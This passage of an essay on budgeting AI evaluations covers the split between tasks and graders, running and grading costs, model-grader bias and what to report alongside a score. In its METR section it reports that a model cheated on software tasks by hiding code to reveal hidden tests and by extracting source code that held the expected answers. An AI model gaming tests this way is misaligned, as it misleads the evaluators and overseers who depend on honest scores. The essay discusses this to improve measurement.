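Achim turned the argument into a model of a scientific journal, which shows more clearly when the bottleneck appears. Researchers know how good their own work is, but the editor sees only how ambitious it is. Reviewers give more time when they expect to establish something valuable. Ambitious work used to be hard to produce, which discouraged weak researchers from imitating strong ones. As AI makes it easy, the editor has to use more reviewing time to tell weak researchers from strong ones. Beyond some point, both the supply of reviewing time and the amount of verified knowledge stop growing and may fall.

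If the editor could see quality directly, cheaper production would never reduce either of them. Better checking tools and more informative early screening also ease the bottleneck, and submission fees that depend on a paper's scope can too. Achim's results are theoretical, but they suggest that a journal overwhelmed by AI-written papers might gain more from a good first filter than from recruiting more referees.

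### Tasks or graders?

Someone who runs a benchmark has to divide a fixed budget between more tasks and more graders per task. Suppose each task costs c to prepare and run, and each grading costs g. With n tasks and k graders per task, she spends

n(c + kg).

Scores vary between tasks, because some are harder than others, and between graders of the same task, because graders disagree. If T is the variance between tasks and G the variance between graders, the variance of the average score is

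T/n + G/(nk).

Adding tasks reduces both terms, while adding graders reduces only the second. The budget fixes n once she has chosen k. Substituting that value of n and multiplying out gives a variance proportional to

Tc + Gg + Tgk + Gc/k.

Only the last two terms depend on k. One rises with k and the other falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

k = √((c/g) × (G/T)).

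Medical researchers use this formula to decide how many measurements to take from each patient. *Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials* derives it for trials in which patients share a therapist. *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* gives an example in which recruiting a patient costs 60 and each measurement costs 10. The formula gives 3.74 measurements per patient. The study would cost 12,180 with one measurement per patient, 8,640 with three, 8,400 with four and 8,580 with five, so taking one measurement more or fewer than the best number adds little to the cost.

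Suppose half of all verdicts on a benchmark are passes, and two graders of the same work agree 70% of the time, about as often as GDPval's experts did. Then G is 0.15 and T is 0.10. The evaluator has $50,000, and each task costs $400 to prepare and run.

| Price of one grading | Best number of graders | Tasks she can afford | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 5 | 95 | ±7 points |
| $100 | 2 or 3 | 83 or 71 | ±9 points |
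| $400 | 1 | 62 | ±12 points |
| $1,200 | 1 | 31 | ±18 points |

When grading is expensive, an evaluator ends up with fewer tasks, only one opinion on each, and a much wider confidence interval. If the tasks already exist and each costs only $10 to run, using one grader per task is best even at $100 per grading.

Studies of human ratings disagree about how to split a budget between more items and more ratings per item, partly because their variances differ. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once gave more stable results than rating half as many documents twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item can give more reproducible results at the same budget. According to *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator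 Modeling* (2026), the best split depends on the dataset and on how the evaluator measures performance. On two datasets, some measures that compare the whole spread of opinions worked with only 1,000 ratings in total, provided each item had 40 to 100. Many ratings per item make sense if the evaluator wants to measure the spread of opinions itself.

The formula assumes that graders' errors average out over many tasks. They won't if one model grader marks everything and favours a particular system's style. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured this effect using 350,000 judgments by a panel of nine model graders. It defined reliability as the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between systems, with 0.8 as the usual minimum. On MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, a single grader drawn from six current models could not reach 0.8 however many questions it marked,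 and five graders were needed.

The smallest differences that Anand's four question sets could reliably detect ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points on a five-point scale, but the median of 60 improvements he collected from published papers was only 0.28 points. Asking the grader which of two answers was better, instead of scoring each one, nearly removed the limit on reliability. But an answer won 8.6 percentage points more often when shown first than when shown second, so the evaluator has to run each comparison in both orders.

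### Running costs and grading costs

Running an AI system and grading its work are separate expenses, though people often quote a single price for an evaluation. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives both for PaperBench. Running an agent on OpenAI's o1 model on all 20 papers cost about $8,000 in model use, and grading with a model cost another $1,320. Having experts grade each submission once, at $1,200 per submission, would cost $24,000, three times as much as running the agent.

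When evaluators repeat runs, running the agents can cost more than checking their outputs. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, cost about $40,000 for 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, so running everything eight times would cost about $320,000. The extra runs can be informative because an agent that succeeds on 60% of tasks in one run may succeed on only 25% of tasks in every one of eight runs. Evaluators can often shrink question-and-answer benchmarks a hundredfold and still rank models in nearly the same order, but Hugging Face estimates a saving of only 2 to 3.5 times for agent benchmarks.

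When runs are cheap, new questions usually add more information than repeats. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Its method therefore uses every available question before varying the wording of the prompt. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives a similar split for model graders, where repeated calls reduce only the grader's random variation.

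A model grader lowers the price per verdict, but measuring its mistakes requires paying experts. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives how much an expert label must cost for the grader to save money. Suppose 40% of outputs are bad, and the grader catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the good ones. The grader then saves money if an expert label costs more than about nine times as much as a model verdict. If only 11% of outputs are bad and the grader catches 70% of them, it never saves money, because measuring its mistakes takes more expert labels than grading the outputs directly. Prediction-powered inference with the best weight avoids this problem.

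Evaluators can also save money by publishing complete logs. Another team can then regrade the same runs, perhaps under a different rule, without paying for new ones.

### Three scores from one set of runs

The grading rule can change a score more than any of these budget choices. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks and detected more cheating than for any other public model it had run with the same agent software. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids as cheating. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

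| How METR counts cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the suite can measure |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Leaving out the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The standard rule, which counts detected cheating as failure, can also err in both directions. It raises the estimate when METR fails to detect cheating, and lowers it when a model cheats on a task it could have solved honestly.

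METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. Someone who saw only "11.3 hours" or only "over 270 hours" would get a very different idea of the model.

### What to publish with a score

Most papers omit much of what a reader needs to judge a score. In Anand's audit of 628 AI papers, only 17% to 20% stated whether the evaluation had run more than once, and 46% to 67% reported any uncertainty. Anyone who publishes a score for long AI outputs should state:

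- what counted as one unit and as an error, and whether the evaluator fixed these rules before seeing the results;
- how many units there were, how many someone checked, and whether chance or judgement decided which ones;
- who the checkers were, how many looked at each unit and how long they took, with the exact version and prompt of any model grader;
- how often the graders agreed and who settled their disagreements;
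- the checkers' detection and false-alarm rates, and how the evaluator measured them;
- the interval around the score, and whether it covers differences between tasks, graders and repeated runs;
- what the score would be under other reasonable rules, especially for cheating, partial credit and outputs that nobody could check;
- the cost of running the system and the cost of grading it, as separate figures, and any time saved after subtracting the time spent on review;
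- who could block or change the report before publication (METR disclosed that OpenAI had to approve its post);
- where other people can find the outputs, the logs and the individual verdicts.
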